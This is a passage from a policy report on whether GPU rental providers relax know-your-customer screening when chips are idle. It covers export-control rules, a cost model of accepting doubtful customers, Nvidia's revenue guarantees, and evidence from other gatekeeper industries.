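# Customer Screening at GPU Cloud Providers When Buyers Are Scarce

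## GPU rental companies, customer screening and the oversight that rests on it

Few organisations own enough AI chips to train a large model, so most developers rent them. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics and now do the arithmetic behind AI models. Rental companies decide whom to serve, and they may check who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the chips for. This is customer screening, which banks have done for decades under the name know-your-customer, or KYC. Governments now rely on it to learn who is building the most powerful AI systems and to keep advanced chips away from companies they distrust. But a provider loses revenue with every customer it turns away. Anyone who relies on these checks therefore needs to know whether a provider with idle chips would check less carefully, or accept a customer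 who rents through a reseller.

### Who rents out AI chips, and how

The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies that rent out storage, databases and ordinary servers alongside AI chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle account for almost two-thirds of the cloud market, according to Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?*. They have other income to fall back on when one product sells badly.

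Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe. They emerged because hyperscalers had secured most of the supply of advanced chips, and start-ups and research laboratories could not get capacity when they needed it. Chip makers wanted more than a handful of large buyers, so they helped neoclouds with early deliveries and finance, and sometimes rented capacity back from them. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 neoclouds worldwide, of which 10 to 15 operate at meaningful scale in the United States. Several began as cryptocurrency miners that already owned GPUs in bulk. CoreWeave, for example, started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, according to Verdict.

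The less well-known providers include small data-centre operators, some with a single site, and marketplaces, which are websites where chip owners list machines for rent. On a marketplace, the owner of a machine may know the renter only as an account. Some neoclouds run their own data centres, while others put their chips in colocation sites, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling. Neoclouds can be very small. A colocation executive told Computer Weekly that he negotiates with a few people who can decide on the spot. A firm of that size probably has few staff to check customers, though nobody seems to have counted those staff.

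Providers sell through long contracts and through self-service. Under a long contract, one customer reserves a whole cluster, often for years. Developers of large models buy this way because a single training job can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026). Lawyers on both sides spend months on such a deal, so the provider almost certainly learns who its customer is. With self-service, a customer opens an account online, enters a payment card and rents a few machines by the hour, and may never speak to an employee.

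Screening suits long contracts better than hourly rental. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, makes the same distinction between training and inference, the running of a finished model. Training customers tend to be large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them generated by software. There are exceptions, since a self-service customer can train a small model and a large company can sign a long contract for inference. Still, a provider that loses a big contract and rents out the chips by the hour replaces one customer it knows well with hundreds it hardly knows.

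Most neoclouds rent bare metal, meaning the provider supplies the machine, the power and the network, and the customer installs everything else. The provider therefore sees little of the software, and most of what it knows about a customer comes from the contract, the payments and the amount of use.

### What customer screening is

Banks screen their customers because people who launder money or finance terrorism have to move funds, and the bank meets them before any investigator does. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, which the PATRIOT Act of 2001 strengthened, requires financial institutions to identify their customers, assess the risk each one poses, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Internationally, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards that its members write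 into their own law. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a similar scheme, modeled on these duties, for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it advanced computing power.

Banks must also find the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls a customer. Suppose a company in Singapore signs a rental contract, but it belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which in turn belongs to a technology firm in Shenzhen. A provider that checks only the name on the contract would treat the customer as Singaporean and miss the Chinese owner. The US Treasury's definition, which Egan and Heim use, covers individuals who exercise substantial control over a company or hold at least 25 per cent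 of it. US export rules instead consider where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A provider may need to know both, and the person with the largest shareholding may live in a different country from the one where the parent company is based.

A provider can establish who a customer is more easily than what the customer will do with the chips. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can collect a statement of purpose but has trouble verifying it. Cloud companies market their services as private, and some have built systems that make it technically impossible for their own staff to see a customer's data.

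### Why oversight turns to providers

Compute-based oversight means supervising AI development through the chips and computing power it uses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four reasons why it might work. Large clusters are hard to hide. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also easy to count, and a few firms control the key steps in making them. Finally, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which is not true of data and algorithms because anyone with a copy can make another. Anyone who needs computing power must own chips or rent them, and the owner can disconnect a renter.

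GPU rental companies are well placed to help governments oversee AI companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them to airlines, which check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding on the state's behalf. A provider can likewise verify customers, keep records and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already have much of the information because they need it for billing. Governments otherwise depend largely on what AI companies choose to report about themselves, and those companies have growing reasons to hide things.

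A provider that bills by the chip-hour can roughly estimate how much computing a customer has done without seeing the customer's code. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days is billed for 43.2 million chip-hours. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total is at most about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Real jobs run well below the peak, and at half speed the total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁶. But the bill doesn't show what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues concluded that the provider would need access to the code and data to find out either.

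Renting also gives a government control that it loses when a chip is exported, because a provider can end a rental at any time but an exported chip does not come back. The US government has few inspectors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, works with a small budget and old technology. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) judged in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that this would not close the gap in resources. They concluded that the most workable checks are those private companies carry out alongside the agency.

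Each provider sees only its own customers. A customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others or move to another jurisdiction, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes. Providers could share information about customers, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors tell each other. Careful screening by most providers is therefore not enough if a refused customer can rent enough chips from the few that do not screen. A provider short of buyers and desperate for revenue could plausibly be one of those few.

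### Whom screening should catch

Providers, regulators and researchers use the word "screening" for efforts to identify at least four kinds of customer, and a provider has a different reason to care about each.

Covered companies are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Many are ordinary businesses with large budgets and a legitimate use for the chips. For years they could not buy the most advanced US chips but could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced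 chips in data centres that give these companies significant computing power. It also covers access through an intermediary, such as a reseller, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. To catch a covered company, a provider has to trace ownership, which earns it nothing and may lose it a customer who pays well.

Sanctioned parties are people and organisations named on a government list, such as the US Treasury's list of specially designated nationals. BIS keeps a related Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Software can compare a name with a list in seconds and at little cost. Because dealing with a sanctioned party is illegal for an American company almost regardless of the product, even a struggling provider has good reason to run the comparison. Front companies that appear on no list are harder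 to detect, because the provider has to trace who owns them.

Providers that sell by the hour screen for fraud whether or not the law requires it, because some criminals do not pay. If a thief opens an account with a stolen card, the provider has to cover the electricity bill and refund the cardholder. Providers have less reason to screen out a criminal who pays on time and uses the chips to harm someone else, for example by cracking passwords or running a scam.

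Developers that fail to report very large models may be entirely respectable. A domestic company with known owners and money in the bank would pass every test described so far, and a salesperson would see it as an ideal customer. The warning sign is the amount of computing it rents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the 90-day rental above, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Egan and Heim had proposed such a threshold so that the burden would fall on only a few customers. They also warned that a developer could split one project into pieces that each stay below it, much as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting limit.

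### Three ways to run out of buyers

For most of 2026 there was no market-wide glut, meaning more chips for rent than customers want at prices that cover the cost. A glut would have lowered rents everywhere and put every provider under pressure at once. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and late October rents rose by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100, citing figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn Data. Ko's *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* reports that Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, said demand still far exceeded supply and he expected all the data-centre capacity due in 2027 to sell. Boroditsky sells compute and so has an incentive to talk the market up, but the rise in rents also suggests strong demand.

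A glut remains possible. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* reported that analysts expect the world outside China to add 51 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, about double the figure for 2026. It also reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 80 per cent of independent neoclouds will have to shut down by the end of the decade. Gartner's forecast rests on an expected gap of about $5 trillion between what companies spend on AI and what they earn from it.

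A single provider can lack customers while the rest of the market is sold out. Many neoclouds depend on an anchor customer, one buyer who supplies a large share of revenue. Microsoft accounted for 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Verdict reported, and McKinsey found that some providers take more than half of their revenue from one or two customers. If such a customer leaves, the chips fall idle at once while the loan payments continue. In a year like 2026 a provider should be able to find new tenants, though perhaps not before the next payment falls due. The trouble visible among neoclouds in late 2026 was mostly investor doubt about the business. Shares in the South Korean neocloud Elice fell more than 30 per cent after their debut, and the Australian company Firmus abandoned its listing, but neither event shows that the company had idle chips.

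Data centres across Southeast Asia lost customers all at once in November 2026. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become leading importers of advanced US chips, largely because data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies. The remote access rule required licences for much of that rental business. It also required licences for many shipments of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Earlier that month, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

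Screening is under particular strain in the region. When there is a glut, or a provider loses an anchor customer, it needs new customers, and they will usually be lawful. But a data centre in Malaysia that was built for Chinese tenants, and filled by them, must now screen them out. It already has a working relationship with them and knows they want its chips, and a reseller with a Singaporean address could offer to bring them back.

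## What it costs a provider to turn a customer away

A provider that refuses a customer gives up the rent that customer would have paid. The refusal costs almost nothing if someone else rents the chips the next day, but nearly the full rent if nobody does, because most of the expense of owning AI chips continues whether or not anyone uses them.

### Costs that continue when chips are idle

McKinsey modelled five years of renting out one Nvidia B200 as bare metal, with no borrowed money. Of every $100 in revenue, about $35 goes on direct costs and $3 on overheads. Depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the chip's working life, takes $54, and the provider keeps an operating profit of about $8. If costs stayed the same, an 8 per cent shortfall in revenue would wipe out that profit. McKinsey estimates that returns go flat once utilisation falls below 80 per cent. A provider that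 borrowed to buy the chips must also pay interest out of the $8.

The provider spent the $54 when it bought the chip, so turning a customer away saves none of it. Much of the remaining $38 is fixed too, because neoclouds rent buildings for far longer than customers rent chips. Their leases run 10 to 15 years, while their customers usually commit for two or three years and at most about five (measuredai, 2026, *Neoclouds*). Nscale's lease in Ward County, Texas, runs for 10.5 years at $65 a month per kilowatt. An H100 draws about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so at that rate the building costs about 16 cents per chip-hour, whether or not anyone rents the chip.

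Electricity is the main cost that falls when a chip is idle. At the Texas site it costs about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 9 cents an hour for one H100 at full load. The examples below use an assumed saving of 30 cents an hour for each idle H100, which allows for more expensive electricity elsewhere and for some repairs and support. The true saving is probably smaller, since idle chips still draw some power.

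A provider also loses unsold hours for good, because it cannot store computing time to sell later. It can wait for a better customer, but rental prices normally fall as a chip ages. McKinsey expects the list price of a B200 to drop from $4.40 an hour to $2.20 over five years.

### When a doubtful customer is worth the risk

Suppose a company that may be a front for a Chinese developer asks to rent some chips. Let m be the margin the provider would earn, meaning the rent minus the costs it would avoid by leaving the chips idle. If the provider refuses, it has a chance s of renting the chips to another customer at margin m0, so refusing is worth s·m0 on average.

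Accepting earns m, but someone may find out. Call the chance of detection q and the resulting loss L. L includes any fine, and also the customers, loans and future chip deliveries that the provider would lose. Accepting is then worth m − q·L on average, and a provider that cares only about money accepts when

m − s·m0 > q·L

The left side is what the provider gains by accepting the customer instead of refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of detection. Some managers would refuse on principle regardless of the result, so the rule measures the pressure on managers but does not predict what any one of them will do.

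Suppose a provider has 300 unsold H100s, and a doubtful customer wants them for a year at $2.65 per chip-hour, about the going rate for a one-year contract in May 2026. After 30 cents of avoidable cost, the provider would earn $2.35 per chip-hour, or about $6.2 million over the year's 2.6 million chip-hours.

If the provider has a waiting list, s is 1 and the next customer pays the same rent. Refusing costs nothing, so even a tiny risk of detection justifies it. If there is only one chance in five of finding another tenant, refusing costs about $4.9 million. A loss of $50 million then deters the provider only if the chance of detection is above about 10 per cent, so a provider that expects inspectors to look at one customer in fifty would take the deal.

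The argument against blaming a glut for weak screening is that providers are also tempted to accept doubtful customers when the market is full. Buyers shut out by the law or by other providers have fewer places to go, so they may offer more than the market rent. If a doubtful customer pays 50 per cent extra, the provider gains about $3.5 million by choosing it over an honest customer from the waiting list. A $50 million loss deters the provider only if the chance of detection is above 7 per cent, which is not far from the threshold when chips are idle.

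| Situation (300 H100s for one year) | Gain from accepting | Chance of detection needed to deter, if L is $50m |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list, everyone pays $2.65 | none | any |
| Waiting list, doubtful customer pays 50% more | $3.5m | 7% |
| One chance in five of another tenant, rent $2.65 | $4.9m | 10% |
| One chance in five of another tenant, rent down to $1.70 | $2.9m | 6% |
| One chance in five of another tenant, doubtful customer pays 50% more | $8.4m | 17% |

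Idle chips and falling rents usually arrive together, but they have opposite effects on the gain from accepting a doubtful customer. Idle chips raise the gain because there may be no other buyer. Lower rents reduce it because the doubtful customer pays the lower rent too. With rent at $1.70, a provider with idle chips gains less from accepting the customer than a fully booked provider gains from accepting one who pays a premium. A provider can also cut its price to attract lawful customers, which raises s. Providers in the hourly market ordinarily cut prices when machines are empty, so a provider would probably try that before knowingly accepting a customer who could ruin it.

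The 50 per cent premium is an assumption, and the little evidence available does not support it for H100s. In mid-October 2026, the benchmark price for renting an H100 by the month in the Yangtze River Delta was 14.32 yuan (about $2.14) an hour, tax included, according to SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000*. An index of neocloud transactions was at $2.74 that week, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so Chinese customers could apparently rent an H100 for less at home. But the H100 dates from 2022, and a Chinese developer that needs thousands of newer chips in one cluster has fewer alternatives and might well pay extra.

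So far the provider has already suspected the customer, but more often it has to decide whether to check. Suppose one customer in twenty is doubtful, a thorough check always identifies them, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. If the provider has a waiting list, uncovering a doubtful customer avoids an expected loss of $5 million and costs nothing in rent, so checking is worth up to $250,000 per customer checked. If the provider has only a one-in-five chance of finding another tenant, the same discovery avoids the $5 million loss but costs $4.9 million in margin. Checking is then worth only about $3,000 per customer, or a few hours of a lawyer's time.

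Checks also take time, which matters little to a provider that has other work for the chips. But if 300 H100s sit idle while a lawyer traces a chain of holding companies, the provider loses about $17,000 a day, or about $237,000 over two weeks, even if the customer turns out to be honest.

### Debt and limited liability

The example assumes a company that could pay $50 million. Shareholders in a limited company can lose only what their shares are worth. If those shares are worth $20 million, a penalty of $50 million or more costs the owners only $20 million, and lenders and the government bear the rest. The chance of detection needed to deter the provider with idle chips then rises from about 10 per cent to about 25 per cent. Raising the fine would not lower it, so a regulator would have to detect more violations or penalise someone other than the company.

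The incentive to accept a doubtful customer is even stronger if the provider will miss a loan payment without them. If it refuses, the shareholders will lose their $20 million. If it accepts, they will lose it only if someone finds out. A manager acting purely in the shareholders' interest would therefore accept even with a 90 per cent chance of detection.

Neoclouds borrow heavily enough that losing a customer's revenue matters. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a private newsletter, that CoreWeave's debt reached about $46.8 billion at the end of September, more than double its level nine months earlier. The company paid $846 million in net interest that quarter and lost $709 million, so without the interest it would have made a small profit before tax. Nscale's debt rose from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months. By late November, the price of insuring CoreWeave's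 debt implied a 68 per cent chance of default within five years, according to a model from S&P Global Market Intelligence. Such prices usually overstate the risk because sellers of the insurance charge extra for bearing it.

Lenders have also become more cautious. Those who had advanced 80 per cent of a chip's value over the summer wanted to lend only 50 to 60 per cent by November, Waters reports, citing an interview on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. An operator buying $10 million of chips must now find $4 million to $5 million of its own money instead of $2 million. Having more of their own money at stake gives owners more reason to avoid a scandal in the long run, but it leaves them short of cash in the short run.

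This reasoning has limits. Limited liability protects shareholders, but a manager who knowingly breaks export law can go to prison. A bankrupt provider's managers will also want to work again. Much of the largest borrowing is backed by contracts with well-known customers. Waters describes a $4.5 billion loan that banks were arranging for CoreWeave against a contract with Meta. CoreWeave cannot offer the chips committed to that contract to anyone else, even if it needs the money. The argument applies most strongly to a small provider that borrowed to buy chips before it had tenants.

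### How easily a provider could find another tenant in late 2026

GPU rental prices fell through 2024 and 2025 as providers added GPUs faster than demand grew. By McKinsey's figures, the H100's list price fell from $3.00 an hour in 2023 to $2.00 in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), providers at the time cared most about keeping their machines full and undercut each other to do it.

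SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the price of a one-year H100 contract and checks the answers against actual deals. Its index rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. measuredai reports that the index rose 36 per cent from May 2025 to May 2026, from about $1.95 to $2.65. In early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for a cluster of just 64 H100s or H200s had nothing left. Providers could choose among customers and demand larger prepayments and longer contracts. Under the rule, s was close to 1. A provider could also have demanded ownership records without losing any revenue.

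By the end of November the market looked weaker, at least for newer chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, which summarises that reporting, gives the details. An executive at a company that runs AI models for others said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20 per cent below October's average. The hourly price of a B200 on Ornn's index fell 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy, though people with spare capacity had more reason to attend.

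SpaceX, which rents out AI chips alongside its rocket and satellite businesses, openly cut its prices. It lowered its quotes for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.00–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026). The same article reports doubt over whether Anthropic would renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s, though Elon Musk replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting from SpaceX. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would forgo about $6 million for each day those chips stood idle, at the $5 an hour it was asking, according to Waters.

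Some providers also had to compete with their own customers. Brokers told The Information that AI developers had rented more compute than they could use and wanted to resell it, and McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, retells the case of a well-known start-up that had already begun doing so. In Asia, the loss of Chinese customers pushed B300 prices down 7 per cent in early November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

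The H100 held up better. Waters reports that Ornn's index was $3.19 an hour in late November, down 4.2 per cent in a month, although the cheapest listing he found was $1.80. CoreWeave listed H100s at $6.16 on demand and about $2.46 as spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can take the machine back at short notice. These figures don't form a single price series because they mix hourly rentals, long contracts, advertised prices and completed deals. In one week of October, the median advertised rate was $3.53, while the transaction index was $2.74. Rents can therefore fall for some time before advertised prices do.

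There is also evidence against a slump. Three firms that publish rental indices, SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn, found prices relatively stable in early December, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則*. Their data come mostly from neoclouds, so they might miss changes at the hyperscalers. In India, customers renewing one-year H100 contracts faced price increases of 50 to 70 per cent, the cloud provider Neysa said in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. These increases are compatible with a recent dip, because those customers had signed in late 2025, when the SemiAnalysis index was near its low. An increase of that size on $1.70 gives $2.55 to $2.89, close to the 2026 level.

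An H100 owner in most markets could therefore probably still find another tenant within weeks, perhaps at a somewhat lower rent, so refusing a customer costs little. For a provider with newer chips in small clusters, or one in South-East Asia, s may have fallen a good deal in a month. Supply is also growing quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia's neocloud partners were on track to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 a year earlier.

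### Nvidia's revenue guarantees

Some neoclouds have a backer that pays them for idle chips. Nvidia guarantees to pay for a minimum portion of a data centre's capacity, which satisfies the banks, and in return takes a cut of the rent above that threshold (Fortune, 2026). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, described the scheme to analysts in August 2026. Goldman Sachs analysts named two Australian companies, Firmus and Sharon AI, among the earliest partners, according to NDTV Profit (2026). Firmus is using the arrangement for a 170,000-chip campus in Batam, Indonesia, due in 2027 and 2028.

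A guarantee makes refusing cheaper. If Nvidia pays g for chips that nobody rents, then refusing a doubtful customer is worth s·m0 + (1 − s)·g, and the provider accepts only when

m − s·m0 − (1 − s)·g > q·L

In the example with one chance in five of another tenant, suppose Nvidia's guarantee replaces half the ordinary margin, so that g is about $3.1 million. The provider's gain from accepting the customer falls from $4.9 million to about $2.5 million, and a 5 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If Nvidia replaced the whole margin, the provider would gain nothing by accepting. The guarantee also makes default less likely, so the owners have more to lose if the provider is caught.

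The minimum covers only part of the building, so its effect depends on how full the building is. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips and Nvidia guarantees payment for 600. If the provider has rented out 300, a doubtful customer who takes 300 more only brings it up to the minimum. That rent replaces money Nvidia would have paid, so the provider has no reason to take the risk. If it has already rented out 700, the guarantee pays nothing for the 300 idle chips, and g is zero. The temptation to accept the customer is then almost as strong as it would be without a guarantee, reduced only by Nvidia's share of the rent. Guarantees therefore reduce the temptation most for providers that are nearly empty, and very little for one that is three-quarters full and short of money for its next loan payment.

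When the building is nearly empty, a new tenant saves Nvidia money, so Nvidia shares the provider's temptation to fill the chips. But Nvidia has better lawyers than a small provider, and far more to lose if the chips go to a customer the law forbids.

Some guarantees don't compensate a provider for idle chips. Nvidia promised to cover up to $860.3 million of Nscale's rent in Ward County, but that money would go to the landlord if Nscale failed to pay, so Nscale gains as much as before from filling its chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy $6.3 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave through 2032, which measuredai describes as absorbing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. This agreement is closer to the revenue guarantee because it gives CoreWeave a lawful buyer of last resort.

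Providers cannot count on this support in every slump. Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the quarter it reported in November, and Kress said the company would be "disciplined and selective", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The backstops take effect only once a partner has built the capacity and can deliver it, so a firm that runs out of money during construction gets nothing. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it had not yet made any payment on its guarantees. But $105 billion of its $118 billion maximum exposure relates to a single campus in Ohio for OpenAI, where the first guarantee will not start until fiscal year 2029. Nobody has yet seen how the guarantees work when many providers have idle chips at once.

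## What happened to gatekeepers in other industries when competition rose

Nobody seems to have measured whether GPU providers check customers less carefully when chips are idle. But economists have studied other gatekeepers, private firms that check their own paying customers on the public's behalf. Garages test cars for pollution, credit rating agencies judge the companies that pay them, and mortgage lenders decide who can afford a loan. Most of these studies compare places or years with many competing firms to those with few. Having more rivals differs from having fewer customers, but in both cases a firm has more to fear from losing each customer.

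### Customers who can go elsewhere

Licensed private garages in New York State test cars for emissions. The state sets the price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot win customers by charging less. They profit mainly from repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and that garages typically kept half of that as gross margin. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year. Failing that Jeep would therefore cost the garage at most about $120 a year in expected margin.

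Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7 per cent of cars fail, one more rival turned slightly more than one in a hundred failures into a pass. The first rival had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a garage had about six.

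Garages close to one another might also pass more cars because they share tricks or serve cars in better condition, so the researchers tested whether fear of losing customers was responsible. Some 442 garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a city's police cars, and these did not become more lenient when they had neighbours. Owners of luxury cars shop around less, and nearby rivals made no detectable difference to their cars' results.

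Competition also raised the pass rate of cars from 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars, which are harder to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the car must then be driven for a while before the computer completes its self-checks. New York let the older cars take the test with two self-checks incomplete and the newer cars with only one.

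New garages responded several times as strongly to each rival as established ones did, but new garages with no rival nearby were stricter than average. Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year and another 34 per cent the year after. New garages are the closest match in this research to a small neocloud with an empty data centre, because both have few regular customers and may not last long. But a neocloud can attract customers by cutting its price, which the garages could not legally do. Bennett and colleagues limit their conclusion about new garages to markets with restricted prices.

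The effect of competition was small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, during which cars failed roughly 2 million tests. Earlier studies of older tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Most of that cheating would probably continue even if garages had no nearby competitors.

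Garages with at least one rival were less likely to be among the strictest tenth in New York State. They were slightly more likely to be among the most lenient tenth, but that difference could be chance. This weaker finding matters more for oversight of GPU providers, because a buyer whom most providers refuse needs only one that accepts. The study also cannot prove that rivals made garages more lenient, because garages choose where to open.

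Domain registrars, which sell internet addresses, are more like cloud companies because they sell online to customers they never meet, some of whom want an address for a fake bank website. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, funded a study called INFERMAL (2024) that compared registrars' prices and practices with the number of malicious addresses registered through each. A fee one dollar lower was associated with about 50% more malicious addresses, while restrictions on who could register were associated with fewer.

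Low prices may attract criminals even if a registrar checks customers as carefully as before, because fraudsters go through domain names quickly and want them cheap. If hourly GPU rents fell, providers could also see more password crackers and scammers without relaxing their checks. A Chinese developer who needs a large cluster is probably less sensitive to price.

### What a firm stands to lose

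Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks became riskier because competition left them with less future profit to protect. When the government insures deposits, a bank's owners can gamble with them, because the owners keep the winnings and the insurer pays for the losses. In Keeley's account, banks had long held back because limits on competition made a banking licence valuable, and a failed bank would lose it. As states and the federal government loosened those limits, the licence lost value and gambling became more attractive. Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

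Economists call the value of this future business "franchise value". In the rule for accepting a doubtful customer, it is part of the loss L that a provider suffers if someone finds out. Suppose the $50 million that the provider with 300 idle H100s stood to lose was the value of its whole business. If new rivals halve that value while the doubtful customer still offers the same rent, the chance of detection needed to deter the provider rises from about 10 to about 20 per cent. The government's penalties then deter less, even though the law and the number of inspectors are the same.

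The argument concerns expected profits over many years, so a provider with idle chips this month may still have a valuable franchise. A neocloud that owns scarce power connections and expects to fill its buildings next year has good reason to screen customers carefully, while one that is about to default has few future profits to lose.

Credit rating agencies similarly depend on their future business. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to judge how likely it is to repay, and investors use the rating for free. The company wants a high rating, but investors want an accurate one. An agency that inflates its customers' ratings earns fees now but risks losing the trust that makes its ratings worth buying.

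Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit ratings until a smaller agency, Fitch, grew through mergers. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this difference to test the effect of competition, comparing Moody's and S&P ratings between 1995 and 2006 in industries where Fitch had a large share with those where it had a small one.

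The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. An increase of one standard deviation (14 percentage points) in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the figure fell to one firm in nine and the evidence was weaker. Companies with more debt, which gain most from a good rating, had the largest increases.

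The ratings also became less informative, which made it harder for investors to know how much to discount them. They explained less of the difference in bond yields. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think that competition gave agencies less reason to maintain a good reputation, because they could expect less profit from it. A lender may not find out for ten or twenty years whether a rating was right, which strengthens the temptation to rate leniently. They note that companies could not have avoided Moody's and S&P by shopping for a more lenient agency, since both rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays.

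Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and they got similar results when they used Fitch's 1995 share to predict its later growth. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after they controlled for industry differences that the earlier controls had missed. The rating agencies are therefore a disputed example and support the argument less strongly than the New York garages do.

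### Relaxed checks in a boom

Mortgage lenders in the United States relaxed their standards when they had plenty of customers. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009) covers mortgage applications in 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. Subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor or short credit histories, grew from 9 to 20 per cent of new mortgages in that time. Where applications grew fastest, subprime lenders rejected a smaller share of them, and borrowers later fell behind on their payments more often.

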